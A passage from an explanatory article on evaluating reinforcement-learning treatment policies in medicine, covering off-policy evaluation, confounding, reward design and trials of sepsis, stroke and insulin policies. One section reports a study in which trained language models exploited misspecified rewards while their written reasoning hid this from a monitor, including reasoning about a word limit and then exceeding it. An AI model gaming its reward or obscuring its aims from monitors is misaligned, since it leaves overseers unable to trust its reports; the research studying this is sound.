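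| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost left out | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Neither detector worked well in every case, and developers who don't know what is wrong with a reward could not tell which one to use. These were simple early detectors, but a better measure of the distance between policies would not solve the whole problem, because a policy can differ from a trusted one by being either worse or better. Detectors that compare actions can also miss small differences that add up, as they did in the glucose simulator.

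### Rules that hold because they never apply

Developers can also write safety requirements as formal rules and check whether a policy obeys them. For example, a rule might require a policy that starts a vasopressor to wean the patient off it before discharge. A policy that never starts a vasopressor obeys this rule, but its record contains no evidence about weaning. Logicians call such a rule *vacuously* satisfied.

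*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) measures how often this happens. The method checks whether each run that satisfies the rule would still satisfy it if the required response were impossible. Suppose a policy obeys the weaning rule in all 200 simulated stays but starts a vasopressor in only ten. The other 190 would pass even if weaning were impossible, so the rule is vacuous in 95% of the stays.

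Bacchiani trained policies on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling into a hole. If the agent stepped on a certain square, it also had to visit a reset square later. Policies with the same reward and perfect record often differed in whether they ever triggered this reset rule. Policies rewarded only for final success were more likely than comparable policies to satisfy the rule vacuously, by never triggering it. Policies also rewarded for progress towards satisfying the rules were less likely to do so. In a simulated taxi task, every trained policy avoided the situation that would have triggered a maintenance rule.

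A policy may avoid the trigger because it treats patients well enough that they never need a vasopressor. That behaviour needs no correction, but developers still need to test separately how the policy weans patients off vasopressors before they rely on it to do so.

Bacchiani proved that retraining the policy without the rule and checking whether its behaviour changes can be misleading. A policy that always obeys the full set of rules also obeys the set with one rule removed, so it earns the highest possible reward in both training runs. Chance may determine whether the second run produces that policy or another equally good one. A fairer test trains one policy to do something and another to avoid it, and in the grid this produced clearly different behaviour. The method calculates its results exactly, which is feasible only in small environments, so a hospital policy would need estimates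 from samples.

### Reasoning that leaves out the reward

Reading a language model's written reasoning is another way to look for shortcuts. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that this can fail even when the rewards depend only on the final answers, which was not the case in Google's faulty training run.

Researchers trained three models on three tasks, with rewards that contradicted the instructions. The rewards favoured exceeding a word limit, preferring answers from a particular company's model, and writing code that passed some tests but failed others. Another language model, acting as a monitor, read the instructions and the reasoning, but not the answer, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing a different aim. On average, the trained models exploited the reward in 87% of their answers, and the monitor flagged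 only 18% of those cases. Some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times as much. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

In their remedy, Yan and Hewitt first show a language model high-scoring and low-scoring answers from the first training run and ask it to describe what the reward favours. They then train a new model with this description included in half of its attempts, so that it learns to mention the real aim even when the description is absent. This raised the share of exploiting answers that the monitor flagged from 18% to 85%. It also caused more false alarms about correctly trained models, and the models trained this way still exploited the reward in 79% of answers.

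The descriptions may be more useful than the retraining. According to one, the reward favoured answers from Gemini regardless of quality, and a developer who read that could correct the reward. However, these rewards openly contradicted the task, and a subtle flaw in a clinical rubric would probably be harder to describe.

### When the standard is also a proxy

Most of these methods compare a reward or a policy with what clinicians prefer, do or recommend. That standard is also a proxy for what is good for patients. People build learned policies partly to improve on current practice, and a policy that succeeded would disagree with clinicians too. If developers reject every surprising recommendation, they will also reject any that are better than current practice.

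Knox and colleagues largely avoid this problem by testing only comparisons on which people clearly agree. For example, a discovery about driving is unlikely to show that crashing is better than staying parked. Medicine has such comparisons too, but they can be used to catch only gross errors, and there is no such clear agreement on many decisions about fluid and vasopressors.

Ren and Liao describe their audit as a necessary screen that cannot prove a policy improves outcomes. This caveat addresses the risk that people will trust a policy because it passed, but not the risk that the audit will reject a good one. Their lactate test combines fluid and vasopressor into a single measure of treatment. A policy that responded to rising lactate by giving much less fluid and somewhat more vasopressor could score as reducing treatment, although some doctors favour that strategy and large trials have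 not ruled it out. Reporting the two doses separately would let a clinician see that fluid fell while vasopressor rose.

The best reply is to treat each surprising recommendation as a reason to read the chart and examine the data, as Ji and colleagues did. They distrusted the advice for the bypass patient because it rested on six cases and her lungs already showed signs of fluid. Both reasons would hold even if doctors' usual practice were wrong. A real improvement could also look strange at first, but it should be supported by data from many more than six patients and a plausible explanation of why it works.

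## What evaluation on past records can and cannot show

Reading charts can reveal a dangerous recommendation, but a hospital also wants to know how its patients would fare overall if doctors followed the policy. Developers usually try to estimate this with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of patients whom doctors treated without the policy. The AI Clinician's estimated advantage over doctors was calculated this way.

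### Importance sampling

Suppose doctors give a vasopressor to 20 of 100 similar patients, and 15 of those 20 survive. To estimate what would happen if all 100 received the drug, one can use *importance sampling*, which here means counting each treated patient five times and ignoring the other 80. The estimated survival rate is 15 × 5 / 100, or 75%.

The same idea works for a series of decisions. The probability of a patient's whole history H depends on the doctors' choices and on how the patient responds to them:

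P_b(H) = P(s₀) × Π π_b(aₜ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here Π means multiplying over all the steps, and π_b is the behaviour policy. Under the policy being evaluated, π_e, the formula is the same with π_e in place of π_b. The patient's response to a dose does not depend on who chose it, so those terms cancel when one probability is divided by the other:

w(H) = P_e(H) / P_b(H) = Π π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

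This is the method's great attraction, because nobody has to model how the body responds to treatment. The value of the new policy is the average return R over the histories it would produce, which equals a weighted average over the histories doctors did produce:

V = Σ P_e(H) R(H) = Σ P_b(H) w(H) R(H)

With records from N patients, the estimate is therefore

V̂ = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains that this estimate is right on average but can vary enormously from one sample to the next. If a policy recommends exactly one treatment in each state, any patient whose doctor chose differently even once gets a weight of zero.

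The weighted form divides by the total weight instead of the number of patients:

V̂ = Σ wₙRₙ / Σ wₙ

Weighted importance sampling keeps the estimate of a policy's value within the range of returns that patients actually had. It introduces some bias, which shrinks as the sample grows. The AI Clinician study used this method, and Sivaraman and colleagues used it to assess their newer system on 6,928 patients.

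### Eighteen decisions in three days

A policy that makes a decision every four hours makes 18 decisions in three days. Suppose a database holds 20,000 patients who each stayed for all three days, and doctors chose the policy's action half the time at each step. The chance that a patient's treatment matches the policy at all 18 steps is 0.5¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144, so the expected number of matching patients is about 0.08, and most likely there would be none.

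If one patient's treatment matched the policy by chance and the patient survived, that patient's weight would be 262,144. With a reward of 100 for survival and no discounting, the ordinary estimate would be 262,144 × 100 / 20,000, or about 1,311, although the maximum possible value is 100. The weighted estimate would be exactly 100, which looks reasonable but depends on a single patient. If doctors agreed with the policy 80% of the time, about 360 patients would match, and at 90% about 3,000 would.

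The *effective sample size* measures how many patients an estimate really depends on:

ESS = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has a weight of 97 and the other three have weights of 1, the effective sample size falls to 1.06.

Gottesman and colleagues tested a learned sepsis policy on 3,855 patients, and on average only 25 of them had a weight above zero. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay leaves fewer chances for the policy and the doctors to disagree. Even a policy that always recommended the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

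The weights are also uncertain because researchers have to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each treatment. If the true probability is 50% at every step and the estimate is 45%, the weight after 18 matching steps is 6.7 times too large. Researchers often limit the weights. For example, *EHR-MPC* (2026), a study of sepsis treatment, caps each step's ratio at 10, which makes the estimate steadier but adds bias. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that give several treatments some probability, so that more patients count toward the estimate. Such policies would also let doctors choose among treatments.

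### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the need for whole histories to match. It estimates the value of each treatment in each state, assuming that the new policy makes every later decision:

1. Split the records into single steps, each with a state s, a treatment a, a reward r and a next state s′.
2. Start by assuming that every treatment has a value Q of zero.
3. For each step, calculate the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the treatment the new policy would choose next, whatever the doctor did.
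4. Train a model to predict this target from the state and the treatment. Its predictions become the new Q.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle, then average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the patients' first states.

In the first round, the model learns only about the final reward. Each further round carries that information one step back, so an 18-step stay needs about 18 rounds. A patient who received one dose that differs from the policy's choice still contributes to the estimate.

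Step 3 is the weak point. If doctors rarely gave the treatment that the policy would choose next, that treatment's value must be estimated from little data, and the estimate becomes part of the target for the previous decision.

The evaluation can also share the policy's errors. A learned policy chooses whatever looks best in its training data, including treatments that look good by chance. In Komorowski and colleagues' data, for example, the aggressive treatment looked good for the bypass patient because it had succeeded in all six patients who received it. An evaluation model fitted to the same six records would also rate it highly. Testing on new patients guards against such chance results, but not against data-processing errors like those in the insulin simulator.

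These weaknesses are clear in simulations, where the true value is known. In *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), bias caused most of fitted Q-evaluation's error on one simulated sepsis task, while random variation caused most of ordinary importance sampling's error on both sepsis tasks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a non-clinical simulation in which fitted Q-evaluation could not rank policices when the records came from a single policy. Its estimates had correlations of −0.04 and −0.33 with the true values in two such sets of records, compared with 0.70 when the records came from a mixture of policies. Hospital records come from many clinicians, which should help if those clinicians treat similar patients differently.

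### How the assumptions fail in intensive care

Both methods assume that the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. If something is missing, the result is *confounding*. According to *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023), this assumption is likely false for the Boston sepsis records, because doctors probably used information the database does not contain.

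Comfort care that isn't visible in the records can make a policy look better than it is. Take 100 patients who look identical in the records, and suppose that the vasopressor has no effect on them. Doctors give it to 80, of whom 56 survive. Of the 20 who don't receive it, ten are in comfort care and die, and seven of the other ten survive. The clinicians' survival rate is 63%. Importance sampling estimates 70% for a policy that gives everyone the drug, because 70% of treated patients survived. The apparent gain of seven percentage points comes entirely from the patients in comfort care, whom the drug would not have saved.

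This error favours policies that recommend more vasopressor, as the AI Clinician did. Komorowski and colleagues excluded some of these patients, but it would be hard to guess how many remained, because Ren and Liao cite research in which withdrawal of life support preceded anywhere from 0% to 84% of deaths in intensive care.

Another assumption, *overlap*, is that doctors sometimes gave each treatment the policy recommends to patients in the same state. This often fails for the sickest patients in intensive care, because nearly all of them receive aggressive treatment. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients. Many of those who received aggressive treatment had died, and the records included hardly any untreated patients to show that doing less would be worse.

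The states must also preserve the differences between patients that affect the evaluation. Suppose half the patients in one state have falling blood pressure and half have rising blood pressure. Doctors give a vasopressor to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The correct weights for treated patients are 1.25 and 5, but an evaluator who sees only the combined state will give them all a weight of 2. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) proved in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* that, for a single decision, merging patients whose correct weights differ can make a policy's value impossible to determine, however many records there are.

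The choice of states can also change the policy itself. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated this four times with different random starting points. The new policies matched the first on only 26% of treatment choices.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician's score

Three of the AI Clinician's developers also worked on a 2018 study by Gottesman and colleagues, published a few months before the AI Clinician. In that study, the policy that seemed best under a version of weighted importance sampling gave no patient any fluid or vasopressor. Only patients who had received neither treatment matched this policy, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill.

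In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed the same thing in the AI Clinician's published results. In most of the 500 repetitions, giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians' decisions. Jeter and colleagues argued that the learned policy could benefit from a similar bias. If it disagreed with clinicians about very sick patients, those patients' deaths would count against the clinicians but hardly at all against the policy.

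Suppose 80% of patients are easy to treat and 95% of them survive, while half of the difficult patients survive. The doctors' overall survival rate is then 86%. A policy that copies the doctors for easy patients, but recommends a treatment for difficult patients that none of them received, would score 95%, because only the easy patients' records match its recommendations. In a large enough sample with good overlap between the policy's recommendations and the doctors' choices, some difficult patients would have received the recommended treatment, and their outcomes would count in place of those that don't match.

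In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug score reflected only the healthiest patients. They denied that the learned policy had the same problem, since it recommended more vasopressor than doctors had given. This is a partial answer, because the policy in the example could recommend a lot of vasopressor for the difficult patients and still be judged only on the easy ones. The reply does not give the effective sample size or the severity of illness among matching patients, which would have helped to settle the question.

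Komorowski and colleagues showed that their model of how patients respond to treatment closely reproduced the death rate under the doctors' own decisions. In the simulation, 22.47% of patients died, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is weak evidence that the model is accurate for treatments that doctors seldom chose.

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, with one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluid and vasopressors. For one patient, it recommended no treatment during several hours of low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that a single case proved little. They also found it odd that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, and suggested that outside factors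 probably explained it. The objection is fair, but these evaluations are unreliable because doctors' decisions can depend on factors missing from the records.

The other main evidence for the AI Clinician was a graph showing that mortality was lowest when doctors gave roughly the dose the system recommended. Gottesman and colleagues tested this kind of evidence by drawing the same graph for their learned policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. All three graphs showed the lowest mortality near the recommended dose, and for vasopressors they were indistinguishable. Komorowski and colleagues noted another limitation of their graph, which used each patient's average difference from the recommendation. A patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less therefore counted as a perfect match.

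### An apparent gain in stroke care

A study of stroke treatment shows how evaluators can mistake differences in patients' initial condition for a benefit of the policy. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) used a registry of 129,033 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals. Its main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. In the acute phase and again at discharge, the policy chose among six drug strategies, mostly combinations of statins and drugs that prevent clots.

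Rhee first compared five families of learning algorithms on the same reward, and none showed an improvement over doctors. The study also tried 14 reward designs. The standard one was based on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death), three months after the stroke:

reward = −score/6 − 0.3 if the patient died + 0.1 if the score was 0 or 1

The initial reward function also included a small reward for early improvement, although the measurement this required was missing for about 80% of patients. With this reward function, fitted Q-evaluation estimated a gain of 0.0069 over doctors. When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse within 72 hours, the estimated gain rose to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002.

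But a patient's score at three months depends heavily on how severe the stroke was to begin with. Rhee trained a model to predict the score from information that did not include treatment, and it explained 70% of the variation. The adjusted reward was then

−(actual score − predicted score)/6

A patient with a predicted score of 4 who ends up at 3 gets a reward of +0.17, and one with a predicted score of 1 who ends up at 2 gets −0.17. The standard reward would have been higher for the second patient.

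| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| Standard outcome and penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| Adjusted outcome | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| Adjusted outcome and unadjusted penalty | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| Adjusted outcome and adjusted penalty | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
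| One-year outcome (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| Adjusted one-year outcome | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

After full adjustment, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Even before full adjustment, it was only 0.0101, about 6% of one point on the Rankin scale, where a point is worth 0.167. The adjustment may also have removed some real benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's conservative estimate, but correcting for that would still leave a very small effect.

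Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*, meaning that the reward reflects how ill patients were at the start as well as how well treatment worked. The results support the warning better than they support this explanation. The predicted score is fixed before treatment, so subtracting it changes the true value of every policy by the same amount and leaves the true difference between a policy and the doctors unchanged. If the estimated difference changes, the evaluation probably had not fully separated the effects of severity from those of treatment.

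Several things could each account for part of the change. The prediction model used 743 features and the policy's state only 421, so the adjustment may have corrected for differences in severity that the state did not include. The adjusted reward also dropped the extra terms for death and good recovery, and the study trained new policies on the new rewards.

The study also tested the *E-value*, a popular check for confounding. It measures how strongly a hidden factor would need to be linked to both treatment and outcome, at minimum, to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which would normally suggest a very robust finding. Rhee concludes that the check does not cover confounding through the reward. The value may also be high because Rhee calculated it in an unusual way, first dividing the gain by its standard error. With this method, a trivial gain can get a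 high E-value if the estimate is precise enough.

### Rhee's six checks

Rhee turned these lessons into a checklist. The first step concerns the common shortcut of taking a policy's value directly from the Q-values learned in training instead of running a separate evaluation.

| Step | Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on the training values alone if they are at least twice as high | Training values were 5 to 131 times as high |
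| 2 | Check that the effective sample size is at least 10% of patients | 0.21% |
| 3 | Calculate an E-value | 4.70 for the standard reward, 18.37 with the penalty |
| 4 | Adjust the reward for patients' initial condition | The gain fell to +0.0025 |
| 5 | Compare the result with other methods of estimating treatment effects | One method's estimate shrank by 75% after adjustment, and another found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes |
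| 6 | Check whether results hold in subgroups | A difference between severe and mild strokes remained, but a pattern across hospitals disappeared |

In the second result, the effective sample size was only 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, although there were just two decisions per patient. If a policy recommends treatments that doctors rarely give, there may be too few matching patients even when each patient has few decisions.

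The checklist comes from one registry, and Rhee says it still needs testing elsewhere. Rhee applied it to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician, and found that none reported fitted Q-evaluation. This is a little harsh on the AI Clinician, which was published in 2018, because *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) credits the method to a 2019 paper.

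### When estimators disagree

Because each method has its own weaknesses, researchers often report several. Many add a *doubly robust* estimate, which starts with a model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. For a single decision, it is the average over patients of

Q(s, π(s)) + w × [r − Q(s, a)]

The first term of the doubly robust estimate is the predicted value of the policy's choice. The second compares the patient's actual outcome with the model's prediction for the treatment the patient received. With enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the weights are right. In a small sample, the second term may correct little of the model's error. Gottesman and colleagues found that their doubly robust estimates favoured the learned policy, but that the advantage disappeared when they used a weighted estimate without the model.

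Pei and colleagues evaluated their sepsis policies with both fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust estimate, and reported the effective sample size and the size of the weights. These diagnostics can reveal a poor estimate, but good values don't guarantee that the estimate is accurate. If the evaluated policy is identical to the researchers' model of the doctors, every weight is 1 and the effective sample size is the full 500 patients. Pei and colleagues point out that this is true even if the model describes the doctors badly.

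They also note that doubly robust estimates can fall outside the possible range. In their study, survival counts as +1 and death as −1, so an estimate of 1.2 would imply a survival rate above 100%. They compute their 95% intervals by resampling patients while keeping the fitted models fixed, so the intervals leave out uncertainty about the models.

Estimators can also agree on which policy is better and still disagree widely. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) used three estimators to compare a learned policy with clinicians.

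| Estimator | Learned policy | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

All three favour the learned policy, but they differ by about 9 points on the value of the clinicians' decisions. That value should be the easiest to get right, because researchers can average the returns in the records. Until someone explains the discrepancy, a difference of less than one point between the policies is hard to trust.

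The choice of method can determine which policy ranks highest. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The results varied considerably with the evaluation measure and how the researchers set up the problem, and in some cases random policies beat the learned ones.

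### A perfect estimate of the wrong reward

Better estimators and more patients could reduce many of these errors, but the evaluation would still measure only how well a policy scores on the stated reward. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that a policy can make poor decisions even if its designers had every important variable and a perfect evaluation. For example, a policy rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets might give harmful amounts of vasopressor. A perfect evaluation would show that it reaches those targets, just as it would show that giving no insulin was the cheapest policy in the earlier example.

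Researchers can partly guard against this by estimating other outcomes too. Importance weights depend only on the treatments, so the same weights work for any outcome in the records. In the insulin example, researchers who estimated hospital admissions as well as cost would see that the cheapest policy was also the most harmful. But they have to realise that admissions matter, and the records have to include them. If nobody followed patients up after they left hospital, no evaluation method can estimate how many would have been able to live at home a year later.

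## Testing a policy before it treats patients

Past records also can't show what happens once doctors start acting on a policy's advice. Finding out requires trying the policy on new patients, which researchers seldom do. Of the 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the test. Two used a simulator, and the other 45 used only past records.

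Many of those 45 policies were probably not worth a trial. Still, with so few trials, nearly the whole field relies on retrospective estimates, and in the simulated insulin trial such estimates greatly overestimated how well some policies would perform.

### From simulator to randomised trial

Developers can test a policy in several ways after a retrospective result and before routine use. One is *shadow mode*, in which the software makes and stores recommendations for current patients, but nobody acts on them.

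| Stage | Faults it can expose | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with virtual patients | Dangerous doses, and errors that build up over many decisions | Anything the simulator leaves out, such as rare side effects |
| Shadow mode | Missing or late data, software faults, patients unlike those in the training records | The effect of the recommendations on patients |
| Simulated ward, where clinicians use the policy on invented patients | Confusing displays, bad advice that clinicians accept, good advice that they reject | How real patients respond to treatment |
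| Small supervised trial | Frequent harm, and advice that does not fit the ward's routine | Uncommon harm, and whether patients would have done as well without the policy |
| Randomised trial | Worse average results than usual care, whatever the cause | Harms that nobody measures, very rare harms, and which fault caused a bad result |

A simulator lets developers see the full consequences of a bad policy. But if they build the simulator from the same records as the policy, it will reproduce the records' errors. For instance, the AI Clinician's own model of patients predicted that a man who had died in reality would survive every simulated stay.

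Shadow mode shows whether the policy can work with a hospital's live data. A blood result listed at eight o'clock in a historical table may not be back from the laboratory by then in practice. The weakness of shadow mode is that every recommendation starts from the patient's condition under the doctors' care. If a policy would give 100 millilitres more fluid than doctors every four hours, the software will record 18 small disagreements over three days, but in real use the patient could receive 1.8 litres more.

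In a simulated ward, researchers can plant bad advice, which they could not ethically do with real patients. Sivaraman and colleagues did a simple version of this with written cases.

A randomised trial deals with confounding because the patients whom doctors treat with the policy's help are chosen at random. It can also show that sound advice makes no difference, as the trial of a language model in primary care suggested.

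### Three trials with 36 patients

The three trials in Frost and colleagues' review included 36 patients in total. All 36 used the learned policy, so there was no separate comparison group of similar patients who did not use it.

In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai to develop and check a policy that recommends insulin doses. An expert panel then set reference doses for 40 past patients. The policy's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior ones. Next, specialists reviewed the policy's recommendations at the bedsides of 20 current patients. At a second review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5% of the recommendations.

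In the final trial, doctors used the policy to help treat 16 patients with insulin for five days and adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average blood glucose fell from 11.1 millimoles per litre in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while the share below it stayed just over 1%. No patient had severe low blood glucose.

This is encouraging, but these patients were admitted to hospital to get their glucose under control, and ordinary care would presumably have lowered it too. The safety result is also weak. Even if the policy caused severe low glucose in 17% of patients, a trial of 16 would have about a 5% chance of finding no cases. The main outcome was average glucose, and the policy's reward was also based on glucose levels, so the trial tested whether the policy could earn its reward in real patients much more than whether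 the reward was right.

*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that plans exercises, drinking and toilet visits for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. The reward depended on whether the men stuck to their training and completed tasks, with penalties for abrupt changes and for approaching safety limits. The researchers left leakage out of the reward because it responds slowly and differently in each patient, and measured it separately.

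Sixteen men used the app for three months, and the median number of leaks fell from seven a day to four. If the men had done all their exercises and leaked as much as before, this design would have exposed a gap between the reward and the goal. It is much worse at showing that the app helped, because many of the men would probably have improved without it. Eleven were within three months of surgery, and Fan and colleagues note that symptoms typically last 3 to 12 months.

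The remaining trial involved Parkinson's patients with an implant that sends electrical pulses into the brain to reduce tremor and slow movement. Standard devices stimulate at a constant strength, which drains the battery and can impair speech or walking. Gao, Feng and colleagues (*Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, 2023) trained policies to adjust the strength continuously and tested them on four patients during monthly clinic visits. Between visits, they retrained the policies on all the data so far, ranked the candidates by off-policy evaluation and chose the most promising for the next visit.

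The learned policies controlled symptoms about as well as constant stimulation and used significantly less energy. The researchers judged symptom control by movement tests, tremor readings from a watch, the patients' own ratings and brain signals. The off-policy estimates ranked the policies accurately.

The treatment probably explains much of that last result. Gao and colleagues could collect data from a controller that picked strengths at random within a set range, which removes much of the confounding and gives records of many different actions. No hospital could choose vasopressor doses at random. They could also return to the same patient a month later with a better policy, whereas a patient cannot repeat an episode of septic shock. Even so, tests during clinic visits provide little evidence about months of use at home.

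### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) offers perhaps the strongest recent candidate for a sepsis trial. Noradrenaline (norepinephrine) is the usual first vasopressor for septic shock. Doctors may then add vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels through a different mechanism. Guidelines recommend adding it when the noradrenaline dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026).

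The OVISS policy makes a much simpler choice than the AI Clinician. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, it recommends either starting vasopressin or waiting. The researchers developed it using the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals, then tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. The table compares its recommendations with doctors' decisions at the outside hospitals.

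| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median noradrenaline dose at the start (micrograms per kilogram per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median time since the onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |

When care matched the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, plausible range 0.73 to 0.91).

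The reward deserves a closer look. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises intensive care research, lists its parts:

- −20 for death
- +1 for each hour of survival
- +1 if blood lactate falls over the next six hours
- +1 if low blood pressure reaches the target within four hours
- +3 if the organ failure score falls over the next six hours
- +1 if the noradrenaline dose falls over the next four hours

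Without the smaller bonuses, a patient who dies after 44 hours in intensive care scores 44 − 20 = 24, the same as a patient who is well enough to move to an ordinary ward after 24 hours. The Bottom Line uses this example to question the weights. The study's discount factor of 0.99 makes the problem worse, because the patient who died then scores 22.8 and the one who left scores 21.4.

Some of the bonuses also favour vasopressin whether or not it improves the patient's outcome. The drug raises blood pressure, which lets doctors reduce noradrenaline, and the reward gives a point for each of these effects. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* describes two large trials in which vasopressin reduced the need for noradrenaline but not overall deaths. A policy could therefore collect points by starting vasopressin in patients whose outcomes it does not improve.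 This may partly explain why the policy recommended the drug for 87% of patients.

The estimated gain over doctors, 31 points per patient, supports the same conclusion. About 40% of the patients died, so removing the penalty for every death would have added only about 8 points on average. If the estimate uses the same scale as the reward, most of the gain must come from longer survival times in the records or from the smaller bonuses. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *ABC’S of AI* that small repeated rewards could outweigh the penalty for death, and they suggest repeating the analysis with a reward that prevents this. When the OVISS researchers gave all parts of the reward except death equal weight, the learned policy no longer scored better than doctors.

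### How much benefit is plausible

Murray and colleagues also think the apparent benefit is larger than one would expect. In randomised trials, vasopressin and similar drugs had a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a plausible range from 0.87 to 1.04.

The gap is smaller than it looks, because an odds ratio makes an effect look larger than a relative risk does when deaths are common. If 40% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 lowers this to about 35%, a relative risk of 0.88, which is within the range from the trials. The trials also compared giving the drug with not giving it, while the learned rule is meant to pick the right moment for each patient. The size of the benefit alone is therefore a weak reason to dismiss it.

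Confounding is a better reason to doubt the result. The records did not show whether patients had received the right antibiotics promptly or whether surgeons had dealt with the source of infection. The E-value was 1.46, so a fairly weak unmeasured confounder could explain the whole result. The researchers also tested their method on an outcome vasopressin cannot influence, whether a death fell in an odd or even block of time, and found no false effect. This is little reassurance, because the test would miss a confounder such as late antibiotics, which could make death more likely without making it more likely to fall in an odd block.

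Earlier trials give mixed support to an early start. In the VANISH trial, described by Hiroto and colleagues, patients began vasopressin at a median noradrenaline dose of about 0.16, and deaths did not differ significantly between the vasopressin and noradrenaline groups. Vasopressin showed no overall benefit among the 778 patients in another trial, VASST, but among those with less severe shock, 35.8% of the vasopressin group had died by 90 days, versus 46.1% of the comparison group. Subgroup results like this are often not confirmed in later trials. Hiroto and colleagues call a start at around 0.2 promising but still investigational.

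Even if earlier vasopressin saves lives, a hospital may not need a learned policy to provide it. OVISS compared its policy with a few simple rules, such as starting vasopressin once the noradrenaline dose exceeded 0.7 or lactate exceeded 4. Murray and colleagues point out that these rules start vasopressin later than current guidance suggests, and would have preferred thresholds of 0.25 for the dose or 2 for lactate. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

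### VASSPR tests a threshold

A large trial, VASSPR, has compared early and late vasopressin, but it does not test the learned rule. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's design. Enrolment began in February 2024, more than a year before OVISS appeared.

Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho each alternated monthly between two strategies, with the first chosen at random. The hospitals recommended starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute under one strategy, and 0.4 under the other. The main outcome is death within 28 days.

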